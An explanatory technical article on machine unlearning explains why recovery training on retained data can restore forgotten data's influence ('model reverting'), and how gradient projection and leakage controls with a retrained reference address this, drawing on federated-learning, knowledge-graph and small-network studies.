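# Model reverting after unlearning: why recovery training can restore forgotten data, and how gradient projection counters it

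## Unlearning, recovery training and the terms needed

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some training data from a trained model. This usually makes the model less accurate on other data, so developers commonly follow it with recovery training, a short period of further training on the data that remain. Model reverting happens when recovery training moves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) back toward their values before unlearning and restores the influence of the removed data.

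*Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which ten parties, called clients, jointly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each client held photographs from half of the classes. One client then left and wanted its data removed from the model. Before training, the researchers had planted a backdoor in that client's photographs by stamping a small mark on images and giving them a false label, so that the shared model learned to give that label to images with the mark. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of marked images that the model labels this way, and a low ASR after unlearning is a sign of forgetting.

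| Stage | ASR | Accuracy for the nine remaining clients |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| After unlearning | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| After further training by the nine | 60.2% | 65.8% |
| Trained from scratch without the tenth client | 0.9% | 58.3% |

The nine clients got all their accuracy back, and most of the backdoor came back too. None of them held marked photographs. The model trained from scratch on the same nine clients' data hardly responded to the mark, so those data cannot account for the return by themselves. (That model had 200 rounds of training against 2,000 for the original, so its lower accuracy is poor evidence of what losing one client costs.)

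### Unlearning and the retrained reference

The forget data are the training data to be removed, and the retained data are the rest of the training data. The original model, w0, is the trained model before any unlearning, and w stands for the current weights. Deleting the forget data from storage does not change w0, which still contains whatever it learned from them.

The legal motive for going further is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data rights, but not an absolute one.

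The most straightforward way to comply with an unlearning request is to train a new model from scratch on the retained data alone. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) calls this exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning edits or fine-tunes the existing model instead, which is faster but does not guarantee that the data's influence is gone. The model trained from scratch, called the retrained reference, is important even when nobody intends to deploy it, because faster methods are judged against it. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) counts an unlearning method as effective if the resulting model performs about the same as one trained without the client. The goal is therefore to match the reference, which does not necessarily mean scoring zero on the forget data.

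Retraining takes a lot of resources, and every new deletion request would start it again. In *Federated Unlearning*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) compared retraining with their unlearning method, using a small network and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To reach 98.13% accuracy, retraining needed 453 megabytes of communication from the clients, while their method needed 167. The gap was wider on harder image sets, where retraining needed up to 24 times as much communication. It is unsettled whether a person can insist on retraining regardless of cost. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) cite legal scholars who read Article 17 as supporting the demand, and guidance from the French regulator that high cost may justify a refusal.

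### Federated learning

In federated learning several clients train one model without pooling their data. The clients may be phones, or a handful of organisations such as hospitals or banks that cannot lawfully or comfortably share records. The European Union's *Federated Learning* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central server coordinates the work:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
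2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each client sends back the new weights, or the change in them.
4. The server combines what it receives into one model and sends that out again.

One pass through these steps is a round, and training repeats rounds until the model is good enough or the planned number is reached. The standard way to combine the clients' weights is federated averaging, in which the server takes their mean, counting each client in proportion to how much data it has. If a hospital with 300 records returns 2 for a weight and one with 100 records returns 6, the new shared value is (300 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 400 = 3.

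This makes it difficult to remove a client's contribution. The server never sees the data, and every later round starts from an average that already contains that contribution. Some methods log every client's past updates to correct for them later. Halimi and colleagues object that such a log is itself a privacy risk, since updates can leak information about the data used to compute them.

### Gradients, distances and projections

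Reverting is movement in a particular direction, which can be described with a little vector arithmetic. Real models have thousands to billions of weights, but the definitions are the same for a model with two. In this example, the original model is w0 = (1, 1), and unlearning has moved it to w = (4, 5).

**Loss gradient.** The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. Its gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If the loss on the retained data is L(w) = ½(w₁ + 3)² + ½(w₂ − 4)², the gradient is (w₁ + 3, w₂ − 4), which equals (7, 1) at the weights (4, 5). Training multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (3.3, 4.9) and the loss falls from 25 to 20.25.

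**Distance.** The distance between two weight vectors is the length of their difference. Here w − w0 = (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. After the training step just taken, the difference is (2.3, 3.9) and the distance is about 4.5. The step improved the model on the retained data and also brought it closer to the original.

The **dot product** of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (7, 1) · (3, 4) = 21 + 4 = 25. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, negative when they point broadly opposite ways, and zero when they are perpendicular. Here it is positive, so the gradient points partly in the direction from w0 to w. Since training moves against the gradient, a small step will shorten the distance to w0.

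**Projection.** Any vector splits into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it. For example, if the chosen direction is (3, 4), the vector (7, 1) splits into (3, 4), which lies along it, and (4, −3), which is perpendicular because (4, −3) · (3, 4) = 12 − 12 = 0. In recovery training, projecting a gradient means discarding the part along the chosen direction and keeping the perpendicular part.

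### Gradient ascent, and why it needs a repair

Training subtracts the gradient of the loss to teach the model a set of data, so adding the gradient should do the reverse. In gradient ascent, the leaving client computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and steps along it to make the model worse on those data. The method is popular because it takes few rounds and needs no log of past updates, but it also tends to badly damage the model.

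Gradient ascent causes trouble partly because the loss has no upper limit. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.22 at a probability of 0.8 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so ascent never reaches a maximum. Halimi and colleagues warn that several steps of ascent will probably produce something close to a random model. Pan and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested their own method with plain gradient ascent in place of a loss with a lower bound. Retained accuracy, meaning test accuracy for the clients that stay, fell from 65.8% to 22.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 43.7% to 1.4%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among its hundred classes.

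Clients also share every weight. An ascent step raises a remaining client's loss whenever the leaving client's gradient has a positive dot product with that client's gradient, which is common. Pan and colleagues counted these conflicts on MNIST with ten clients, each holding two of the ten digits. Under the method of Halimi and colleagues, the unlearning update conflicted with an average of 7.4 of the nine remaining clients per round.

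As a safeguard, that method already keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models. It still cut average retained accuracy to 38.8% in the CIFAR-10 case above. Individual clients ranged from zero to 88.9% after the unlearning, so such a model could not be handed back to nine hospitals.

### Recovery training

Recovery training is further training on retained data after the unlearning step, to restore lost accuracy. In the federated setting, the remaining clients run ordinary training rounds without the client that left. Mora and colleagues consider this often necessary, and it remains current practice. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models divided between clients and server, includes a recovery stage on retained data only and reduces the updates most relevant to the forgotten data.

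Both Halimi and colleagues and Pan and colleagues call this stage "post-training". For language models, the word covers the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which is not involved here.

A short recovery can look harmless. In Halimi and colleagues' tests on MNIST with five clients, one round of training after unlearning brought accuracy on clean images to 95.3%, while the backdoor worked on 11.38% of marked images, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Pan and colleagues allowed 200 rounds for unlearning and recovery together, with at most 100 for unlearning, and most of what the same method had removed came back. The experiments also differ in data and number of clients, so the length of recovery is not a proven explanation. Even so, an ASR measured right after unlearning, or one round later, does not test the model that will go into use.

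### Membership inference

The backdoor test works only if someone planted a backdoor before training, which in practice means in experiments. Membership inference, which needs no backdoor, is an attack that tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in the training data. One version uses the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on examples they trained on. If the attack picks out the forget data no more often with the unlearned model than with the retrained reference, that is evidence in favour of the unlearning. Neither test has official standing, and Graßhoff and colleagues found no standard way for an organisation to verify approximate unlearning.

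### Where the name comes from

Pan and colleagues named the problem "model reverting" in a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They traced it to the low loss that the remaining clients still have near w0, which draws the weights back there. Their method, Federated Unlearning with Orthogonal Steepest Descent (FedOSD), projects the recovery gradients to keep the model from moving back.

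*FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls reverting "relearning" or "rollback", and defines it as a positive dot product between the total change during recovery and the direction from the unlearned model to the original. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) studies a related effect, "benign relearning", in models that store facts as links between entities. It gives the retrained reference the same further training and counts only the recovery beyond what the reference shows, since a model that never saw a fact can sometimes infer it from the remaining facts.

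"Reverting" is narrower than "relearning". It requires both that the weights move back toward w0 during recovery training and that the forgotten data's influence returns. Neither a rise in accuracy on the forget data nor a shrinking distance to w0 is enough on its own to establish reverting.

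## Why training on the remaining data can restore forgotten data

Recovery training can move the weights back towards the original model's weights, w0, because w0 was a good model for the retained data and unlearning often leaves the weights near it. This can happen even though recovery training uses no forget data and its loss has no term that favours closeness to the original model.

### The slope back to the original model

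Pan and colleagues explain reverting with a contour map of one remaining client's loss. The original model, w0, lies in a basin where this loss is low, because the client's data was used in the original training. Unlearning moves the weights up the side of the basin, but many federated methods do not move them far. The weights stop on a slope that leads back to the region around w0, and ordinary training then moves them down that slope.

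The anchor direction, a = w − w0, turns this picture into something measurable. It points from the original model to the current one. If g is the gradient of the retained loss at w, the squared distance to w0 after a step with learning rate η is

|a|² − 2η(g · a) + η²|g|².

When g · a is positive, the middle term reduces the distance, and for a small η it outweighs the last term. In federated recovery, the server averages the clients' gradients, so the average of their dot products with a determines whether the model moves toward w0 or away from it. A single client with a negative dot product will not stop the model from returning to w0 if the other clients' positive ones outweigh it.

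For a bowl-shaped (convex) loss L, the sign of g · a follows from the damage that unlearning did. A convex function never dips below its tangent, so L(w0) ≥ L(w) − g · a, which rearranges to

g · a ≥ L(w) − L(w0).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the retained loss is higher after unlearning than it was at w0. A neural network's loss is not convex, so we can only say that the average of g · a along the straight line from w0 to w equals L(w) − L(w0). When this difference is positive, the retained loss slopes down toward w0 on average along that line, but it may not at w itself, because there may be a ridge between the two models. The closer w is to w0, the less likely a ridge is to separate it from the original basin.

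The vector a is also the gradient of the anchor term, ½|w − w0|², which is small when the model is close to the original. A descent step on this term would move the model straight back towards w0, but recovery training takes no such step. In Pan and colleagues' algorithm, the remaining clients minimise their ordinary loss, and the anchor term appears only in the check that decides whether to project a gradient. The pull towards w0 comes from the retained data, and a only measures it, so ordinary recovery does not need a stored copy of w0.

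Pan and colleagues tracked the distance to w0 in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. During recovery, the distance fell under all three earlier unlearning methods that let the backdoor return, and the ASR ended near 60% for each. This correlation does not prove that moving back toward w0 restored the backdoor. Better evidence is that removing the part of each client's gradient that led back to w0 prevented most of the backdoor's return.

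High loss on the retained data is not enough to cause reverting. MoDe, another method in the comparison, retrains a second model alongside the first and uses it to guide the unlearning. It cut accuracy on the retained data to 19.9%, far below the level under the methods that reverted, yet the backdoor's ASR fell from 6.6% to 3.5% during recovery.

### Repairing shared weights

The contour map shows where the weights go, but not why forgotten data should come back with them. Fazel and colleagues give a more useful account of this. They study knowledge-graph embeddings, models that store each entity and relation as a row of numbers and score a fact from the rows of its two entities and the relation between them.

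Suppose such a model must unlearn the fact that Ada works for Acme. Unlearning moves the rows for Ada and Acme until the model ranks this fact low. The model also uses Ada's row to score a retained fact, that Ada lives in Leeds, so that score gets worse too. Further training on the retained fact moves Ada's row back, and the deleted fact regains its rank even though this training never used the deleted fact.

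To work out how much of the edit comes undone, Fazel and colleagues treat the model as linear near w0. Let φᵢ be the gradient of the score of retained fact i. A displacement a from the original weights then changes that score by φᵢ · a. Recovery tries to cancel these changes, so its loss is ½ Σ(φᵢ · a)², and the gradient of this loss is g = Σ(φᵢ · a)φᵢ. Taking the dot product with a gives

g · a = Σ(φᵢ · a)².

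A sum of squares is positive unless every term is zero, so in the linear model the condition for moving back towards w0 holds as soon as unlearning has changed the score of at least one retained fact.

The same model gives the amount that survives. The displacement splits into perpendicular directions, each with a sensitivity λ, which is the sum of squared changes in the retained scores for a move of length one. After T steps of gradient descent, the fraction of the displacement left along a direction is

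(1 − ηλ)ᵀ,

provided that ηλ is at most 1. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, a direction with λ = 1 keeps 0.5% of its displacement and a direction with λ = 0.01 keeps 95%. After 5,000 steps the second direction is down to 0.7% as well. A direction with λ = 0, to which the retained scores do not respond at all, keeps everything however long recovery lasts. Recovery thus first undoes the changes that harmed retained predictions most, and it reaches the others later. A model that passes a test after a short recovery may fail it after a long one.

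This formula assumes that training returns every retained score to its old value, even a score that unlearning improved. Real training is unlikely to reverse an improvement. Fazel and colleagues also analyse a one-sided version in which recovery repairs only damage. In that version, recovery does not undo any part of an edit that harms no retained fact.

Recovery training can undo an edit even when most of the retained facts produce no gradient. The embeddings are trained with a margin loss, which is zero for any fact that already scores better than randomly altered versions of itself by a set margin, so only facts that fall short of the margin produce a gradient. The facts that unlearning damaged most are those whose scores depend most strongly on the direction of the edit, so correcting them moves the shared embedding row back along that direction. This also changes the scores of every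 other fact that uses the row.

As a first check of this account, Fazel and colleagues built hybrid models that took one block of weights from after the further training and the rest from before it. Using the later rows for entities in the forgotten facts reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise in those facts' ranking, while using the later relation rows reproduced at most 5.4% in the three unlearned models. This places the return in the entity rows, but these cover 11,412 of the model's 14,541 entities, so the result does not narrow the location much. The same rows also accounted for the rise in the retrained reference, which had no edit to undo, so finding the return in shared weights does not show that reverting caused it.

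The second check compared predicted and actual recovery for 1,000 forgotten facts in one unlearned model. The correlation was 0.53, but the rank correlation was only 0.21. When the facts were grouped into fifths by predicted recovery, the average actual change in score rose steadily from 0.003 in the lowest fifth to 0.459 in the highest. The predictions were far too low, however, averaging −0.009, a slight further loss, while actual recovery averaged 0.159. Real training differs from the linear model in its loss and its optimiser, and the gradients φᵢ change as the weights move. Fazel and colleagues find that less of an edit survives in practice than the formula implies. The formula is therefore reasonable for identifying which changes are fragile, but it predicts poorly how much will come back.

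### A two-direction example

A model with two weights can show the effect. Let its displacement from w0 be a = (x, y), and let the retained loss be ½x², which depends only on x. Let forgetting be x + y, where a higher value means less of the forget data's influence remains. Suppose unlearning has moved the model to (0.8, 0.6), which is at distance 1 from w0 and gives a forgetting value of 1.4.

The gradient of the retained loss is (x, 0), so g · a = x², which is 0.64 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, each recovery step shrinks x by a tenth and leaves y unchanged.

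| Recovery steps | x | y | Retained loss | Distance to w0 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.320 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Recovery ends at (0, 0.6). Repairing the retained loss completely has also undone 0.8 of the 1.4 units of forgetting, or 57%. The weights stop 0.6 away from w0, where the gradient of the retained loss is zero. A model can therefore lose most of its unlearning while its weights are still well away from the original ones.

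How much recovery training restores depends on the direction in which unlearning moved the weights. The points (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4) also have forgetting of 1.4. From (1.4, 0), recovery returns to w0 and restores everything. At (0, 1.4), nothing changes because the gradient is already zero. A test of forgetting alone, run immediately after unlearning, would score all three models the same.

Weights can move closer to w0 without restoring forgotten data. In the example, if forgetting depended only on y, the path from (0.8, 0.6) would still shorten the distance to w0 from 1 to 0.6 but would restore nothing. A positive g · a predicts only that the weights will approach w0. Whether forgotten data return depends on the dot product of g and the gradient of forgetting. For x + y, that gradient is (1, 1), and its dot product with g = (x, 0) is x, which is positive here, so each recovery step reduces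 forgetting.

Both functions in the example are much simpler than those in a real network, where the original model is rarely an exact minimum of the retained loss and forgetting is rarely proportional to displacement.

### Erased clauses that return

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for this reversal in networks small enough to interpret from their weights. Each two-layer network learned a logical formula made of clauses. A clause is true when all its variables are true, and the formula is true when at least one clause is. A clause stands in for a concept that somebody wants to remove. One formula had 16 variables in four clauses of four. Some first-layer neurons have large weights on the variables of a particular clause, while others suppress false positives.

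The researchers erased one or two clauses in three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** raised the loss on examples of the target clause.
- **Task vectors** came from training the network further on the target clause, recording the change in its weights, and subtracting that change from the original network.
- **Distillation** trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

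They tuned each method on one standard formula until the network detected no examples of the target clause and still detected the other clauses as well as possible. Then they trained the erased networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted a clause as recovered once the network detected it in 80% of the examples that satisfied it. The table gives the results when this further training used only the other clauses. The medians cover only the runs that recovered.

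| Erasure method | Variables in different clauses | Median epochs to recover | Runs without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Separate | 37 | 54% |
| Gradient ascent | Partly shared | 25 | 17% |
| Task vector | Separate | 14 | 17% |
| Task vector | Partly shared | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | Separate | None recovered | 100% |
| Distillation | Partly shared | 59 | 94% |

A clause could return even when the training set contained no examples of it. This happened faster and more often when clauses shared variables, as expected from the shared-weights account. Clauses with no variables in common also returned in many runs, presumably because they still share neurons. For comparison, when clauses had separate variables, training on the target clause itself restored it after a median of 7 epochs if it had been unlearned with gradient ascent and 10 if it had been unlearned with task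 vectors.

The erased networks also stayed close to the original in the way that Pan and colleagues describe. Kodama and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of weights point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The distance from the original was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after task vectors. It was about 1 for the distilled networks, which started from random weights.

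Distillation is an imperfect control. The distilled networks never held the original weights, and the clause hardly ever returned in them, but they also failed to learn it in 60 epochs of training on all the clauses, including the target. The schedule was therefore too short or too gentle for them to learn much that was new. The comparison is still evidence of leftover knowledge, because many networks erased by gradient ascent or task vectors regained the clause from data that lacked it, while the distilled networks could not learn it even from data that included it.

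#### Did the weights reverse direction?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why forgotten data returns. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights would undo it, or training on the other clauses might push the weights back specifically towards their old values. To decide between these, they looked at each neuron and each clause and compared the change needed to get from the erased network back to the original with the change that further training actually made. They then computed the parallel fraction, the share of the second change's length that lay along the line of the first.

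When the model was trained on other clauses, the average fractions were 0.96 to 1.00 after unlearning with task vectors. After gradient ascent, they were 0.96 to 0.99 when clauses had separate variables. When clauses shared variables, they were 0.98 for the erased clauses and 0.77 to 0.83 for the others. Kodama and colleagues interpret these values as evidence of directed reversal.

Each comparison covers only the weights from one clause's four to eight variables into one neuron, so the vectors have four to eight entries. Vectors with few entries line up by chance far more than vectors with many. Two random directions have an average parallel fraction of about 0.42 in four dimensions, 0.29 in eight, and less than 0.001 in a million. The measured values are well above the averages for four and eight dimensions, so chance alignment does not explain them.

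Symmetry might explain a high parallel fraction. The formula treats all the variables in a clause alike, so erasure should change their weights into a given neuron by similar amounts, and so should later training. Suppose that erasure lowers each of four weights by 0.2 and further training raises each by 0.1. The parallel fraction is 1. It would also be 1 if further training lowered each weight by another 0.1, moving the network directly away from w0 instead of directly towards it, because the fraction is a ratio of lengths and has no sign.

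When clauses had separate variables, more than half of the gradient-ascent runs did not recover the target clause, but the average parallel fraction for target clauses was still 0.98 to 0.99. The fraction can evidently be high even when the clause has not been recovered, although some of those runs may have been on their way to recovering it.

Parallel fractions measured on small blocks can also be misleading about the whole network. If the weights for one clause move back toward w0 and the weights for another move the same amount further away, each block has a parallel fraction of 1, but the dot product of the total change with the direction to w0 may be zero. The signed dot product over all the weights, which Li and colleagues use to define relearning, would settle the question. So would adding random changes of the same length to the erased networks and counting how often the clause returned.

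Directed reversal is still the more likely explanation where the clause returned, because the networks regained a lost function while their weights moved along the line of the erasure. The parallel fractions alone are not enough to establish this, and these networks are far smaller than any in practical use.

### One low-loss region or two

In the contour-map account, the original and unlearned models are in the same basin. Researchers studying mode connectivity test such claims by looking for a path between two models along which the loss stays low. A sudden rise in loss along the path is called a barrier.

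Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied the idea to language models and classifiers. Their main result was that many pairs of models unlearned from the same original had a smooth path between them, with stable performance on both the retained and the forget data. Pairs that differed in the order of training examples or the type of optimiser had larger barriers. These results do not show that the original and the unlearned model share a region.

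Pan and colleagues' account requires the unlearned model to sit on the side of the original basin, where the retained loss slopes down towards w0. A shared low-loss region would not explain reverting, because if the retained loss were equally low all the way from w0 to the unlearned model, there would be no slope to drive the weights back. A method that kept the retained loss low throughout unlearning would leave recovery training with less to repair and, by the same reasoning, a weaker pull towards w0.

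Cheng and Amiri examined the straight line between the original and the unlearned model by mixing the two sets of weights in varying proportions and testing the results. They used MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books from a language model. The mixed model behaved much like the original for a large part of the line, and strong forgetting began only once the unlearned model's share of the mix passed a threshold. Word-for-word reproduction of the removed text faded earlier than the ability to answer questions about it.

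If strong forgetting appears only in the last fifth of the line, recovery training could undo nearly all of it by moving the weights just a fifth of the way back to w0. Cheng and Amiri did not measure this, since they mixed weights and did not follow recovery training, which may not keep to the straight line.

In their one test of further training, Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned an unlearned model on general Wikipedia text, which quickly weakened its forgetting of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The forgetting was more durable in a model made by averaging the weights of several unlearned models, taken from along a smooth path between two of them. They attribute this to the flatter loss surface around the averaged weights, but they did not measure whether either model moved towards w0.

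Their comparison with retrained models is more encouraging for repairing a model. On measures of forgetting, most unlearned models had no smooth straight-line connection to a model retrained without the forget data, but general performance stayed fairly stable along that line for every method except plain gradient ascent. A model can therefore perform well on the retained data without being near w0, so recovery does not have to lead back there.

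## How to tell reverting from ordinary generalisation

Pan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may do better on the forget data after recovery training. One is ordinary generalisation. If the forget data resemble the retained data, training on the retained data improves performance on both. This also happens to a retrained reference model, so it needs no remedy. The other is reverting, where the gain comes from what the model learned from the forget data before unlearning, and the unlearning has partly failed.

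Accuracy alone cannot distinguish reverting from ordinary generalisation. Each client held five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the nine remaining clients almost certainly covered all of the leaving client's classes between them. Any competent model trained on their data would therefore recognise many of the leaving client's unmarked images. The planted backdoor avoids this problem, but a test without one needs a control.

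### What to record during recovery

The easiest check is to measure performance on the forget data, retained accuracy, and the distance |w − w0| before unlearning, immediately after it, and after each round of recovery. If forget performance rises while the distance shrinks, the model may be reverting, and the control below is worth running. If forget performance rises while the distance grows, generalisation is the more likely cause, though the distance alone is not conclusive.

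Measuring every round is useful because recovery does not always peak at the end. When Fazel and colleagues trained one type of knowledge-graph embedding further, excess recovery peaked within the first five epochs for one unlearning method but kept rising until the last few for another. A single measurement at a fixed time would have understated the recovery for one of them.

These tests need the forget data, which only the departing client has in federated learning. The client therefore has to agree in advance either to run the tests itself for a while or to leave a small sample with the developer, who would then still hold data that somebody asked to have erased.

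### Giving the reference the same training

The control is to put the retrained reference through the same recovery training as the unlearned model, with the same retained data, number of rounds and learning rate, and in federated learning the same clients. The reference never saw the forget data, so whatever it gains on them comes from the retained data. Fazel and colleagues subtract this gain from the unlearned model's gain and call the remainder leakage. Let F(w) be performance on the forget data, and let R(w) be the model that recovery training produces from w. With wᵤ for the unlearned model and wᵣ for the reference,

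leakage = [F(R(wᵤ)) − F(wᵤ)] − [F(R(wᵣ)) − F(wᵣ)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that recovery raises the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget data from 10% to 40% and the reference's from 12% to 20%. The gains are 30 and 8 points, so the leakage is 22 points. If the original model scored 60%, its advantage over the reference before recovery was 48 points, and the leakage is 46% of that.

Leakage is also the gap between the two models after recovery minus the gap before it, here 20 − (−2) = 22. Because it measures a change, it can mislead when the starting gap is large. If unlearning had pushed the model down to 0% and recovery had brought it to 20%, the same as the reference, the leakage would be 12 points, although the model would only have made up for excessive forgetting. If unlearning had barely worked and the model had gone from 50% to 58%, the leakage would be zero, although the model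 would still be 38 points above the reference. Fazel and colleagues produced a mild case of this second problem by running their method without its forgetting step. It leaked almost nothing, but it had removed less than half of what it should have. Reports of leakage should therefore include the gap after recovery.

How much the control matters depends on the data. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested language models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and measured extraction strength, which reflects how much of a memorised answer a model can complete. After further training on retained data, the smaller reference model's score went from 0.064 to 0.063, while that of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 0.086 to 0.284. Nobody can work out an invented author's biography from those of other invented authors, so nearly all of the raw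 rise was leakage. In image classification, Siddiqui and colleagues, whose control Fazel and colleagues adopted, also found that the reference model's score stayed about the same.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to revive whole classes that image classifiers had unlearned. They retrained only the last layer, using synthetic inputs to that layer, and then tested the classifiers on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, a reference model that had never seen the missing class went from 0% to an average of 33% accuracy on it, evidently because features learned from the other nine classes were enough to recognise some images of the tenth. A model unlearned by further training on the retained classes went from 0% to 32%, which is no evidence of leftover memory because the reference model improved as much without any. A model unlearned by a method called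 DELETE went from 0% to 95%, far enough above the reference to be evidence of leftover memory.

Few researchers run this control. Fazel and colleagues list 14 studies of relearning or of methods meant to resist it, and in ten of them no retrained model received the same further training. Pan and colleagues used a retrained model as a reference for the ASR, but they did not train it further alongside the unlearned models either. This omission matters little for a backdoor, since more training on unmarked photographs should not teach a model to respond to the mark, but it would be serious for ordinary accuracy.

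### Deleted facts in two knowledge graphs

Fazel and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the training facts from each of two public knowledge graphs, FB15k-237 (14,541 entities and 272,115 training facts) and CoDEx-L (77,951 entities and 551,193 training facts). They trained three types of embedding on each graph (TransE, TransH and RotatE), which use different formulas to score facts.

The researchers compared their method with two published unlearning methods. GraphDPO trains the embedding to score made-up alternatives above the deleted facts. ZeroFisher estimates how the nearby entity rows would have differed without those facts and changes the rows accordingly. After unlearning, every model and the reference received the same further training on true facts, some retained and some new to all the models, but none deleted. The researchers tried 48 versions of this training. For each method,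 they used half of the test facts to choose the version that caused the most leakage and measured the leakage on the other half, so the results are close to a worst case for each method.

The measure is mean reciprocal rank. The embedding ranks possible answers to a question such as who employs Ada, and a fact scores 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if third, and so on. Straight after unlearning, GraphDPO's forgetting looked nearly complete. On FB15k-237 with TransE, the original model averaged 0.273 on the deleted facts, the reference 0.221 and GraphDPO 0.230. The table shows the effect of further training, with each row taken at the epoch when that method's leakage peaked. The reference's gain differs between rows because leakage peaks at different epochs and the training versions differ.

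| Unlearning method | Its gain | Reference's gain | Leakage | Leakage as share of what should be gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 76% |
| ZeroFisher | 0.093 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 129% |
| KAU | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 37% |

Without the control, an auditor would have counted GraphDPO's whole gain as returning memory, even though a model that never saw the facts gained nearly half as much. Testing only at release would have missed the reverting. ZeroFisher's share exceeds 100% because its excess gain was larger than the original model's advantage over the reference. That share is an average across ZeroFisher runs that varied widely, with some forgetting hardly anything and others far too much.

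The researchers' own method, KAU (Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning), begins each forgetting step by sampling facts that later training might use. It predicts how training on them would move the entity rows, then applies the forgetting loss to the predicted position. A deleted fact therefore has to rank low both where the rows are now and where later training is expected to leave them. A second term keeps the scores of retained facts close to their original values, so that later training has less to repair. Compared with GraphDPO, the stronger of the published methods, KAU cut leakage by 46–63% on FB15k-237 and by 50–82% on CoDEx-L, depending on the type of embedding. It also ranked the retained facts better. Removing the prediction step more than doubled the leakage in a comparison at similar depths of forgetting.

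KAU reduces the return of deleted facts but does not stop it. On FB15k-237 with TransH, 72% of the deleted facts still came back. The method also depends on a property of these embeddings that deep networks lack, which is that a fact's score involves only three rows of numbers, so the prediction takes little computation.

The control is also noisy. When Fazel and colleagues retrained the reference with two other random seeds, KAU's leakage with TransH came out at 0.021, 0.013 or 0.017, depending on which reference they subtracted. The ranking of the methods did not change, and the leakage was well above the noise. But if a leakage measured against a single reference is one or two points, it is worth training another reference before drawing a conclusion.

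### What each indicator can miss

**Distance to the original model.** If this distance falls, the weights are moving back toward w0, but the two-direction example showed that this doesn't necessarily restore forgotten influence. Forgotten influence can also return while the distance stays constant, if the weights move around w0 without getting closer to it.

The distance between the original and unlearned weights is also a poor predictor of how much forgotten data will return. Chen and colleagues unlearned a small language model with two methods, NPO and RMU, which moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77. Training on retained data then raised extraction strength by 0.09 for NPO and 0.31 for RMU. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount that returned was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that models further from the original always recovered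 less. The further training in this 30-model comparison included forget data, which makes it a harsher test than ordinary recovery. Adding random noise to the weights also produces a large distance, but it makes the model useless.

The backdoor attack success rate (ASR) is informative only if it differs widely between the original model and the reference. In Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with clients holding half the classes, this gap shrank quickly as the number of clients grew and each one's influence fell.

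| Clients | Original model's ASR | Reference's ASR | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.4% | 0.9% | 74.5 points |
| 20 | 22.6% | 0.6% | 22.0 points |
| 50 | 8.5% | 6.9% | 1.6 points |

With 50 clients, Pan and colleagues still mark the method of Halimi and colleagues as reverting, because its ASR rose from zero to 4.6% during recovery. That is lower than the reference's 6.9%, so although the weights may well have moved back, this ASR is no evidence that the client's influence returned. It makes sense to work out the ASR range before starting, and to choose another test if that range is only a few points.

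Another weakness of a low ASR is that it reflects only one artificial association, between the mark and the false label. Unlearning or recovery may break that association while leaving the model with much of what it learned from the client's real photographs. The backdoor can also fade simply because the model keeps training on unmarked images. A high ASR after recovery is therefore strong evidence of failure, but a low one is weaker evidence of success.

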